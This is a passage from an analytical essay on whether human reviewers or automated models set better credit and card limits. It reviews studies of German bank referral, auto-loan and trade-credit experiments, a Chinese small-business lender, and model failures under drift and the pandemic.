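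German banks already work this way. Züger and colleagues studied consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten worked for lenders, and the rest came from organizations such as debt counseling services, the credit bureau Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. The researchers used these accounts to identify who and what influences a loan decision. They did not compare the decisions with later defaults, so the study describes referral but does not show that it improves lending.

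The bank's system combines its own data on the customer, such as income and account history, with an external credit score, usually from Schufa. It then displays a colored light. Green means the front-desk employee should generally approve the loan, and red means the employee should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently. The interviewees said these systems follow rules that management set and do not use machine learning.

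Front-desk employees can see the scores but cannot decide a case when the light is clearly green or red, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article from HIIG, the Berlin institute that ran the study. They mostly advise customers, help them avoid mistakes on the form and pass on unclear cases. The analyst has the final say on a yellow case.

The study's best examples of human judgment did not depend on the system showing a yellow light for a borderline score. One advisor described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system registered no income and would always have rejected him. Another recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan after an employee suggested processing it by hand. In such cases the system can be wrong even when the score isn't borderline,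 so a rule that refers only borderline scores will miss them. Somebody has to notice the problem, and in Germany that is often the employee who meets the applicant in person. Someone who applies for a card on a phone has no such employee, and one banking expert complained that online forms lack even a free text field for explanations.

### What gives a reviewer real influence

A reviewer's ability to change much depends on more than formal authority. Züger and colleagues put the analyst's freedom to reassess a case near the center of their list, though they add that more freedom does not by itself produce better decisions. Reviewers also need to understand the system. Some employees who used the system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it was a set of rules. People who overrate a system this way may be slow to challenge it.

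Incentives also matter. An analyst whose bonus depends on loan volume will take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. If a bank punishes individual mistakes, the safest course for an analyst is to agree with the recommendation, because any mistake can then be blamed partly on the system. Other factors the study lists are personal contact with the applicant, the reviewer's experience, and how reviewers see their own profession. Some reviewers thought human expertise was superior, while others trusted the "more objective" machine.

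The technology also matters, including the quality of the data, how complex the decision is, whether the system uses rules or statistical learning, and whether its screens show how it reached a recommendation and have room for unusual circumstances. The bank must also have a way to escalate special cases, have competent people supervise the system, and routinely record and correct its errors. Outside the bank, staff shortages, economic conditions and the law affect how much time and freedom reviewers get.

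Several of these conditions are harder to meet with the machine-learning models now spreading through card lending. Unlike a rule-based system, a boosted-tree model may have no single rule that an analyst can look up to see why a light turned red.

### Where practice is heading in 2026

A survey published in October suggests that many bankers expect to move toward full automation. FT Longitude, the *Financial Times*' research arm, questioned 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July. SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), a press release, describes a shift from AI that informs credit, treasury and risk decisions to AI that makes them. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 76% of the executives expected AI to make autonomous "credit or risk" decisions at scale in their banks within five years, 25% expected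 it within two, and 10% said it already did.

The word "or" makes the 76% hard to interpret, because an executive who expected AI to manage only the bank's treasury risk could have said yes. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports the same figure as an expectation about "risk decisions", with no mention of credit. None of the published results single out consumer lending or card limits. The 10% also looks oddly low given that card issuers have let scorecards approve customers for decades, so respondents probably had newer kinds of AI or other kinds of lending in mind.

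The sponsors were SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. SAS also offers AI governance software on Microsoft's marketplace, so the finding that banks are adopting AI faster than they can govern it suits both companies. According to a German release from SAS (2026), AI influenced decisions in business departments at least once a month at only just over half of the banks, although 299 of the 300 said they used it in credit or risk decisions.

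The case for automation assumes a tested and monitored model, so the answers about safeguards are more useful. Only 18% of the executives said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI, and 19% said they monitored in real time whether models were losing accuracy. In addition, 42% said they had no "kill switch" for a model that crossed set boundaries, which leaves a person monitoring such a model with no practical way to stop it. Nearly two-thirds would accept a black-box model if it performed better, although 79% cited distrust of their data as a reason to limit autonomous decisions, and 77% cited regulation.

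The Federal Reserve has not told banks which arrangement to choose. In her July 14 speech, Bowman said that each bank can decide when and how to innovate. ICBA's *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) reports that a week earlier she argued for supervision that fits a bank's size and level of risk. She promised lighter oversight for lower-risk uses of AI, but said that using it in credit decisions about individual customers raises "more substantial legal compliance challenges" than other uses. She did not endorse letting AI make those decisions alone.

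### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement among full automation, referral and the advisory position is about things researchers can measure. The most important is whether reviewers who see the score and some extra facts predict repayment better than the score alone. If they do better on ordinary cases, by enough to pay for their time, the advisory position is right. If they do better only on unclear cases, referral is enough. If they do no better on any cases, the bank should use them only for explanations and appeals.

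Referral also requires the lender to recognize the hard cases in advance. The case of the man with the severance payment shows that a borderline score may be a poor guide to where the model is wrong. The same problem arises on a larger scale when the economy changes or a new kind of customer applies. Full automation is much safer if monitors can detect these errors before the bank has set thousands of bad limits.

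Defenders of automation expect human discretion to let prejudice into credit limit decisions, while defenders of human review expect reviewers to catch a model's unfair results. Either could be right at a particular bank, depending on how reviewers use their overrides.

Most of the arguments so far have judged a decision's accuracy by whether the customer repays or the bank makes a profit. A limit can meet both criteria and still leave the customer with more debt than they can comfortably carry. It is unclear whether an underwriter would set a lower limit for that customer, especially an underwriter whose bonus depends on lending volume.

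## Do human reviewers judge borrowers better than the model?

Whether human review improves lending depends on how often reviewers correct the model's bad credit limits, how often they spoil good ones, and at what cost. The most useful evidence comes from auto loans, trade credit and small business loans. It suggests that reviewers help when they have important information that the model lacks. Often they have no such information, and when they do, their pay or workload can cancel the benefit.

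### When overrides help

Overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions when:

e × c > (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes.

Suppose a model gets 2% of 10,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the 200 errors fixes 100 cases. But if the same reviewer wrongly changes 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 294 errors, and the bank ends up with 394 wrong decisions instead of 200. Even if the reviewer caught all 200 original errors, the 294 new ones would leave the bank with more wrong decisions than before. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the total only if they wrongly change less than about 1% of the correct outputs.

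The same reviewer would be valuable alongside a worse model:

| Model's error rate | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 294 | 200 | 394 |
| 5% | 250 | 285 | 500 | 535 |
| 10% | 500 | 270 | 1,000 | 770 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 | 1,240 |

Referral takes advantage of this. Suppose the bank with the 2% model can pick out 500 cases that contain 100 of its 200 errors. The error rate among those cases is 20%, so the reviewer corrects 50 errors and introduces only 12 new ones. Wrong decisions fall from 200 to 162, and the reviewer looks at one case in twenty.

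If all mistakes cost the same, the condition means that more than half of a reviewer's overrides must be right. When the reviewer looked at all 10,000 cases, only 100 of 394 overrides were right. But if each corrected error saved the bank three times what each spoiled case cost it, the 100 corrections would roughly offset the 294 spoiled cases.

A bank can rarely count directly how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they cause. Lending to a customer with a 4% chance of default may have been a good decision even if the customer then defaults, and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers therefore compare average profits and defaults across thousands of loans. This can show whether reviewers improved the results overall, but it doesn't provide either count.

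### Underwriters against an equation

From 2013, one large American auto lender randomly assigned each loan application, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or an automated system. About 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealerships led to some 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

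Both percentages are relative. The underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit on the money invested, and the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower, in a market where nearly a quarter of loans defaulted. The system also charged about 0.44 points more interest, which accounts for some of the extra profit. Higher rates usually make loans harder to repay, so the lower default rate is good evidence that the system judged risk better.

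The system that outperformed the underwriters was fairly simple. According to Jansen and colleagues, it put the borrower's risk factors into an equation with weights estimated by regression. The underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, then set an interest rate based on the tier. Some of the system's advantage may therefore come from replacing a few broad tiers with a continuous estimate, and a better guideline might have narrowed the gap.

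In this experiment, underwriters and the model performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but underwriters did worse than the model on riskier and more complex ones. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by the likely error in a default forecast for such a loan. The riskier and more complex loans are much like the cases a bank would refer because its model was uncertain, though people who favor referral often expect underwriters to do best with difficult borrowers.

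The underwriters did not see the model's score, so the experiment compares people alone with a model alone. An underwriter who consulted the score might have done better than either. The lender compared profits, in which it had a financial interest, and borrowers who paid the higher rates may not have considered higher profits an improvement.

Indarte (2021), in a conference discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, pointed out that the researchers could not see the rejected applicants. That made it harder to confirm that the lender had given both sides similar applications. Many loans were also still running when the data ended in July 2019, before the pandemic disrupted borrowers' incomes, so the researchers had to estimate the profit on those loans. This is a smaller worry because the system's lead was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose original terms had ended, almost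 the same as in the full sample.

### Reviewers who start from the model's answer

Suppliers extend trade credit when they let business customers pay weeks after delivery. Credit2B, an online platform, uses a neural network to give suppliers a score and a recommended credit line for each customer. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with the platform to test whether suppliers could improve on those recommendations. They gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower each credit line, with instructions to use it to apply their "expertise and private information".

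The suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommended lines than the others, but their total lending did not change noticeably. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and gave a larger share of their credit to customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it, though it should have risen if the model had been right about those customers. The average Experian score of their customers also rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale. Experian is a credit bureau that did not use the platform's lending data.

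The gains came only from private firms with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. Extra discretion made no measurable difference to payment for publicly traded firms or for private firms on social media. Results got worse for customers with many suppliers competing to serve them.

This is a better test of advisory use than the auto experiment, because everyone saw the model's recommendation. But the suppliers without the slider could also depart from it to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Before the experiment, both groups' actual lending differed from the recommended lines by about 50% on average. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Costello was on the platform's advisory board.

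A lender in China's Zhejiang province gives its staff much more freedom. Its loan officers judged small businesses until 2020, and an AI system replaced them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more it could charge riskier borrowers, and because it wanted to reach a broader set of customers. An officer now reads the system's report, spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application, and makes the final decision.

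In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that these officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers offered a credit line of CNY 162,000 where the system had recommended CNY 127,000, charged 14.5% interest where it had recommended 18.2%, and gave borrowers eight more months to repay than it had recommended. The system had recommended refusing the applicant in 61% of the loans.

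The estimated effect of the officers' decisions on profit changed between drafts. In December 2025 the researchers estimated the average effect at about −0.5% of the amount borrowed, with a median near zero. In the 2026 revision they estimated it at +0.2%, with the officers earning more than the system would have on 57% of loans. The officers' average profit of CNY 13,153 per loan is the same in both versions, but the estimate of what the system would have earned fell from CNY 13,377 to CNY 12,109.

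The estimate fell because the researchers changed an assumption about the loans the system would have refused. They first assumed the company would have made these loans at the system's recommended interest rate, which some borrowers might not have accepted. They now assume it would have lent the money at the average rate on the previous month's loans. The new assumption seems more realistic, but the change shows how easily the officers' average effect can switch from negative to positive.

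The estimate also depends on how much people would borrow under a different limit. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the system recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest. The officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew CNY 100,000. The researchers assume the borrower would have drawn half as much under half the limit, so they estimate a profit of CNY 3,491 under the system's terms and CNY 5,933 under the officer's.

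But the borrower drew no more than the system would have allowed. If the borrower had drawn the same CNY 100,000 at the higher rate, the profit would have been about CNY 6,982, and the officer's changes would have cost the company more than CNY 1,000. The officer's changes increased profit only if the lower limit would have reduced the borrowing to less than about CNY 85,000. When the researchers assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount as before, up to the system's limit, most of their results about when officers add value weakened.

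The study also had no data on applicants whom the officers refused. The system would have accepted some of them, and they might have repaid. The study therefore gives no firm reason to think that the officers did much better or much worse than the system on average. It is more informative about which officers did well and when.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with investment advice. Bankers at a large German savings bank revised an AI system's advice and had the final say. They changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same. Customers followed it more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, mostly because they felt more comfortable with it. They earned more as a result. This suggests that borrowers may also prefer human review even when the reviewers' decisions are no better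 than the model's.

### Verification at LendingClub

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) reports a result more favorable to reviewers. It studies loans from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, an American platform that let investors fund personal loans. An algorithm set the interest rates, and some borrowers also went through verification. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, those who had gone through verification paid higher rates, and the extra interest predicted default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate.

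Higher rates can cause defaults, so the researchers used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test whether the extra interest had caused defaults or reflected risk that the algorithm had missed. They concluded that it mainly reflected missed risk. In their view, human screeners interpreted the same information differently and made better predictions.

That conclusion is justified only if LendingClub chose borrowers for verification at random. The company's explanation for customers, *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, lists random selection as only one of four grounds, along with information in the credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual information, and suspicion of fraud. The company gives the example of an applicant whose stated income is high for their job title. Such an applicant is more likely to face verification and probably also more likely to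 default, whether or not a person ever reviews the interest rate. Comparing people with identical credit profiles does not solve this problem unless the profile includes whatever made the application look suspicious.

Verification was also too common to be an occasional random check. Bank Innovation's *Nearly a third of Lending Club borrowers income is not verified* found that about 71% of the platform's loans in the first nine months of 2015 had some form of income verification. American Banker's *Biggest online lenders don't always check key borrower details* reported that LendingClub told investors it had tried to verify income or employment for 91.3% of one set of loans it packaged into bonds.

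Verification also probably did not involve a person reviewing the algorithm's decision. LendingClub's *How Do I Confirm My Income?* describes a request for pay stubs or bank statements to confirm the income stated on the application. The company may also contact the employer. Some checks run electronically through an outside data provider and may not involve a person. None of these checks requires anyone to assess the interest rate.

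The checks can still be worth making. LendingClub found that borrowers had materially overstated their income in about 11% of the bond deal's loans, which is good evidence for having employees check facts. Employees can do this and leave the limit to the model, as with the customer back from parental leave.

### Soft information, incentives and fatigue

The suppliers' gains came from customers the model had little public information about. One supplier told Costello and colleagues that rapport with certain clients reassured them more than the score did. Suppliers in the experiment had dealt with each customer for about ten years on average, long enough to learn how a firm behaves when it is short of money.

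The Chinese officers had to collect soft information in half an hour, but their notes include facts that could reasonably change a decision. One client with a pending lawsuit turned out to be the plaintiff. Another had taken on more debt to renovate a family home, and the work was now finished. A model that only counts lawsuits or tracks total debt would treat both as warning signs.

Chen and colleagues estimated how the officers' contribution to profit differed when such notes or other factors were present. The table gives the differences in percentage points of the amount borrowed. A negative number means the officers did worse, relative to the system, than on other loans.

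| Factor | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approving loans | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
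| Officer approves the loan in the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Sharing a home province with the borrower and being under pressure to approve more loans each worsened officers' results by more than useful facts about the borrower improved them. The company assigned applications to officers at random, so the hometown effect is less likely to come from some officers getting worse borrowers. The effect of the officers' notes is less certain because officers decide what to write, and an officer who is already confident about a borrower may write more to justify a large loan.

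The company deliberately created some of the pressure to approve. It put up a large screen in the officers' meeting room that showed everyone's progress in real time, and officers with more approvals were likely to get larger bonuses. On July 1, 2024, the company began to give the default rate on an officer's past loans the same weight as the number of approvals when setting bonuses. This helped reduce favoritism. The penalty for hometown ties shrank, and notes about family support became more valuable. However, officers who had fallen behind their colleagues and those working in the busiest hours did even worse than before, apparently because the change made a demanding job more tiring.

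The auto underwriters also had reasons to approve loans that were bad for their employer. Indarte notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. Their employer had to outbid other lenders for each loan, so an underwriter could win more contracts by offering borrowers lower rates.

For risky borrowers, the lender demanded a higher rate if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. The underwriters approved a cluster of loans just below that line. After three years, the automated system's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans, and its profit advantage was 27.9%, compared with 10.2% overall. Unlike the system, the underwriters earned commission, so some of their poor record reflects how their employer paid them. A bank with better incentives might see a smaller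 gap.

Competition may explain the suppliers' worst results in the same way, though their choices could have been sensible. A supplier may knowingly accept some late payments to win a valuable customer, which would be a mistake under a model that only predicts late payment. Orders grew 68% more at suppliers with the slider than at the others, but the researchers could not match the extra orders to individual customers, so they could not check whether the sales were worth the risk.

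Fatigue could be a serious problem for anyone who reviews card applications. The typical Chinese officer approved 720 loans in the year, about three per working day, not counting refusals. Officers still did worse in the busiest hours and around national holidays. A card underwriter who spent ten minutes on each application would review 48 in an eight-hour day.

The largest penalty in the table, for borrowers with loans from other lenders, is the hardest to explain. In the December 2025 draft, the researchers treated these loans as complex cases that strained officers' ability to process information. In the revision, they attribute the penalty to officers unwisely distrusting the system, which they call algorithm aversion. The numbers fit either explanation, but the first is closer to what happened in the auto experiment. It also fits a 2022 study by Miao Liu, described by Chen and colleagues,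 in which loan officers at another Chinese lender used fewer pieces of data than a machine learning model and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones. Giving officers fewer such cases would help if the problem is complexity, whereas if it is distrust, the company could show them how their past overrides turned out.

### From these loans to card limits

Trade credit is the closest of these settings to a card limit, because a supplier typically changes only the amount and charges no interest. But the lack of interest also affects how much customers borrow. Costello and colleagues say that customers use their full credit line, while American cardholders use less than a quarter of their limits on average. A badly chosen credit line therefore immediately affects how much a supplier lends, whereas a card limit that is too high may do no damage for years, until the customer loses a job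 and draws on the rest of it. Two months of payment data would reveal very little about whether a reviewer had chosen the right card limit.

A card issuer also has much less soft information than a supplier, because it has never met most of its applicants. It learns a great deal about customers after they open an account, but mainly from purchases and payments that a model can analyze as well as a person can. A card underwriter who reviews an application without calling anyone is in much the same position as the auto underwriters, who worked from a credit file and usually had no contact with the borrower. I expect such an underwriter to do no better against a well-tested scorecard.

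Auto and small-business loans differ from credit cards in other ways. A lender can repossess a car, and a borrower who needs it to get to work has a strong reason to keep paying. The borrowers in the auto experiment were also much riskier than most cardholders, so both the underwriters and the system had more defaults to avoid. A card underwriter would have less to work with than a small-business loan officer, who can ask about suppliers, customers, contracts and lawsuits, because most card applicants have only a job and some bills. Even with all that business information and a half-hour meeting, the Chinese officers had at best a small average advantage over the system.

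Card limits are also too small to justify much of an interview. The revised Chinese figures imply that officers raised average profit by about 8.6%. Under the profit formula used earlier, a card customer with a $6,000 limit and a 4% chance of default earns the bank an expected $75.60 a year. If reviewers could raise that profit by the same percentage, the bank would gain about $6.50 a year. A 30-minute interview costs $20 if an underwriter's time costs $40 an hour, so the bank would need about three years to recover the cost. On a $700 subprime limit, the gain would be about 76 cents a year, and recovery would take 26 years. These estimates leave out the cost of interviewing people whom the bank then refuses.

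Larger limits could justify the expense, and so could a shorter conversation about one specific question. Card applicants with thin credit files, such as young adults and recent immigrants, most resemble the suppliers' little-known customers. A model has few facts about them, and a reviewer might find more. But the reviewer lacks the suppliers' ten years of dealings with their customers and has to ask the applicant or an employer.

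The auto underwriters did worst on the loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict. This is another reason for a bank to refer a case when an employee can find a missing fact, rather than merely because the model is uncertain.

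## How models behave on people and conditions they have not met

Most of the loans in those comparisons came from fairly calm years, and the models scored borrowers who resembled those in their training data. A limit model can do well in those conditions and still fail on applicants the bank used to refuse, on limits it has never offered, or in a recession. Advocates of human review have a stronger case here, since nobody has measured the model's errors in such cases. But reviewers have no track record in them either, so those who hold the advisory position still need to explain why a person would do better.

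### Outcomes the bank never sees

A bank builds its model from customers whose repayment it has observed. It observes repayment only from people it gave credit to, and only at the limit it gave them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this as a missing data problem known as selective labels, a label being the outcome that the model learns to predict. Four invented applicants illustrate it:

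| Credit score | Past decision | What the bank learned | What the bank never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | $8,000 limit | The customer repaid | Whether the customer would have repaid at $20,000 |
| 640 | $1,000 limit | The customer repaid | Whether the customer would have coped with $5,000 |
| 640 | $1,000 limit | The customer defaulted owing $900 | How much the customer would have owed at $5,000 |
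| 580 | Refused | Nothing | Whether the applicant would have repaid at any limit |

A model built from the first three people will still score the fourth by extending the pattern it found among them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns that a model trained only on accepted applicants performs worse when a lender uses it to screen everyone who applies.

The problem gets worse if past decisions depended on facts that nobody recorded. In the earlier group of applicants with a six-month gap in income, half had a 3% chance of default and half had a 9% chance. Suppose underwriters used to phone these applicants and approve only those who had returned to work. The bank's records would then show a 3% default rate for customers with income gaps. A model built from those records would approve everyone with a gap, and if the bank stopped making the calls, the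 true default rate would be 6%. The bank would expect to earn $20.70 per $1,000 of limit but would lose $3.60. Tests on past customers would not reveal the error, because the underwriters had screened out the people the model misjudges.

Limits create a similar problem because banks give larger ones to safer customers. If customers with $10,000 limits default at 2% and those with $1,000 limits at 8%, the difference doesn't show that raising a limit makes default less likely. *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025), which studies personal loans, proposes adjusting for how lenders chose the terms and forcing the predicted risk to move in only one direction as the limit changes. This can stop the model from predicting that higher limits reduce risk, but the model must still estimate how fast risk rises. The champion/challenger tests that card issuers already run give better evidence if the issuer assigns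 limits at random. Even a randomized test of $2,000 and $3,000 limits, however, gives little evidence about how customers would behave with a $10,000 limit.

Lenders fill in some of the missing outcomes by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, a method called "reject inference". Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, did this for US mortgages by checking whether refused applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and auto loans, over the next two years. A card issuer could do the same, but it would learn only how people handled another lender's limit.

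An issuer could also approve a few people it would normally refuse, to gather evidence that analysis of past customers cannot supply. Under the profit formula used earlier, giving a $500 limit to each of 1,000 applicants with a 12% chance of default would have a modest expected cost of $26,100 a year.

Underwriters have the same blind spot, since they never learn how the people they refused would have done.

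### People with thin credit files

Some applicants are unfamiliar to a model because they have little or no credit history. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) counts 7 million US adults with no credit record and another 25 million whose records contain too little to score, together about 12% of adults. The split between the two groups is uncertain. The CFPB has corrected its widely cited estimate, roughly halving the number of people with no record and moving almost as many into the group with unscored records.

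Scores are also less reliable for people with barely enough credit history to produce one. Blattner and Nelson used records on 50 million consumers to test VantageScore 3.0, a common US credit score, on mortgage applicants. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random ranking would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.85 for applicants with 10 to 14 accounts on file and 0.72 for those with one or two, so the score misranked pairs nearly twice as often in the second group.

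Noise of this kind does not push every estimate in the same direction. Blattner and Nelson model a lender that gives a noisier score less weight and relies more on what it knows about applicants in general. In simplified form:

Estimated risk = w × risk implied by the score + (1 − w) × average risk of similar applicants

Suppose an applicant's score implies a 3% chance of default, and similar applicants default 7% of the time on average. If the score is reliable and the bank gives it a weight (w) of 0.8, the combined estimate is 3.8% and the bank approves the applicant. If the score is noisy and w is 0.3, the estimate is 5.8%, just above the break-even point, and the bank refuses the same person. The refusal also keeps the applicant's credit history short, so the next lender has little data to judge them by.

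A more advanced model would not help much. Blattner and Nelson built their own models, including boosted trees that used 219 facts from each credit report. The models were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, and training a separate model for each group barely changed the gap. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit files, such as having few accounts or a past default. The study covered mortgage applicants, and many people seeking a first card have even less on file.

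In ordinary times, this is the best argument for having a reviewer collect new facts. The main alternative is to start with a small limit, which produces a repayment record at little risk.

### When the meaning of the data changes

A model can also become outdated, which statisticians call drift. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes three types. In covariate drift, the applicants change, such as when a card becomes popular with students. In prior drift, the overall default rate changes. In concept drift, the same facts start to indicate a different risk. For example, a restaurant manager with a spotless record was a safer borrower in January 2020 than in April, though the credit file might have looked identical.

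Concept drift can be hard to see in a bank's own results. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, trained one model on American mortgages from 2006 and another on mortgages from 2010. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. Lenders had become much stricter after the financial crisis, so the 2010 borrowers were safer in other ways. The 2006 model predicted a default rate of 2.4% for these 2010 borrowers, below the actual 2.77%, so people with the same characteristics had become riskier even though the raw default rate had fallen.

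The error of 0.37 percentage points is small for a period that includes a financial crisis, and it would change few decisions about people far from the break-even point. But a bank that watched only its total defaults would have missed it. Comparing predicted with actual defaults is a better check, but it is slow.

### Underwriters and models in the pandemic

The pandemic changed borrowers' prospects faster than any lender could retrain a model. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, used the pandemic to compare automated and human underwriting of US auto loans. Issuers of public bonds backed by auto loans must report monthly on each loan, including whether a person or an automated system underwrote it. Khoei studied 4.45 million new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022, about 84% of them underwritten by automated systems.

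Lenders tend to send the harder cases to human underwriters, so simply comparing defaults on human and automated loans would be unfair to the humans. Khoei therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares borrowers just above and just below credit scores where a lender's use of automation jumped. At Nissan's finance company, automated underwriting became 16 percentage points more common at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 points at 660 and by 24 at 700. Someone who scores 719 is much like someone who scores 721, so a difference in defaults across the cutoff probably comes from the underwriting. Khoei combined this design with difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between automated and human loans changed once the pandemic began, so that any constant difference between them drops out.

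Khoei found no clear gap in default rates between automated and human-underwritten loans at these cutoffs before the pandemic. Afterward, automated loans were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36. The gap later narrowed, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models with new data.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. When Khoei pooled the lenders, crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automated underwriting by only about 8.5 percentage points. A one-point difference in defaults across the cutoff therefore implies an effect of about 12 points on the few loans whose underwriting changed. Any error in that difference is multiplied by the same factor, and the margin of error on the 36-month figure runs from roughly 2.5 to 26 points. The estimate also doesn't apply to automated loans in general.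 About 40% of the loans made near the cutoffs after the start of the pandemic were automated, yet Khoei's summary figures imply that only about 0.6% of all those loans defaulted within 24 months.

Khoei also compared lenders that automated everything, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, with lenders that used both methods, such as Toyota and Ally. Default rates at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the mixed lenders, by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 and 2.6 within 36. Their interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points.

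The lenders' different default rates before the pandemic may also distort this comparison. At the mixed lenders, 2.5% of loans defaulted within a year, against 0.4% at the fully automated lenders. Khoei's figures imply that the overall rate then fell by about three quarters, while government aid was supporting household incomes. If it had fallen by three quarters at both types of lender, the mixed lenders' rate would have dropped by 1.9 percentage points and the automated lenders' by 0.3. The automated lenders would then appear to have deteriorated by 1.6 points relative to the mixed lenders, even if their models had worked perfectly. Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores and incomes, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

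Borrowers with weak finances were affected most. The relative rise in 12-month defaults at fully automated lenders was 2.6 points larger for people with below-median credit scores than for those above the median, 0.8 points larger for people with below-median incomes, and 0.5 points larger for people who borrowed a lot relative to the car's value. A sudden loss of income hurts people like these most, so a model trained in good years could easily underestimate their risk. They also default more in normal times, so the aid may have distorted this comparison too.

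### Judgment or caution

If the human underwriters did do better, they may have picked better borrowers or lent less to everyone. Khoei's evidence fits the second explanation better. Borrowers' incomes and the share with a co-borrower did not differ detectably between automated and human-underwritten loans, but the automated loans were larger, both in dollars and relative to the car's value, and carried higher interest rates. Smaller loans at lower rates are easier for any borrower to repay.

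Khoei argues that underwriters also used judgment, discounting credit scores that aid and payment pauses had inflated and anticipating layoffs in exposed industries. That is plausible, but the regressions don't test it. The data also exclude everyone the lenders refused, so the study has its own selective labels problem. Nobody can tell how many good customers the underwriters turned away, and there may have been many, because defaults fell so much overall.

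The two explanations call for different arrangements at a card issuer. If caution was enough, a manager could have the system cut every new limit by a fifth, and no one would need to review individual accounts. But if underwriters could tell which customers were about to lose their jobs, a general rule would be a poor substitute for their judgment. Online lenders to small businesses have acted on the whole portfolio before. They reduced or halted lending in March 2020 as their models became unreliable, according to research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz that Khoei cites.

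A bank that plans to send more cases to human reviewers in a crisis must have those reviewers on staff beforehand. Khoei notes that underwriters had little spare capacity during the pandemic and that new ones take a long time to train. Near the Nissan and Volkswagen cutoffs, the automated share of loans rose from about 28% before the pandemic to about 41% afterward.

### When lenders share a model

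An outdated model at one bank is a problem for that bank and its customers. If many banks use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, and a customer who applies to another of these banks will get the same answer.

American mortgage lenders began sharing models in the mid-1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, each released an automated underwriting system. Fannie's Desktop Underwriter at first applied its existing manual rules, while Freddie's Loan Prospector used new statistical rules that lenders could not see. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, compared the early users of each system, which separates the effect of the new rules from that of automation.

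The new rules let people borrow more. Manual guidelines typically kept debt payments below 36% of income, while Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers at up to 72%. Lenders that adopted it increased lending above 2.5 times the borrower's income by 17%, relative to early users of Fannie's system. Where Loan Prospector's early adopters had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher, house prices were 1.8% higher by 1996 and 3.9% higher by 2000.

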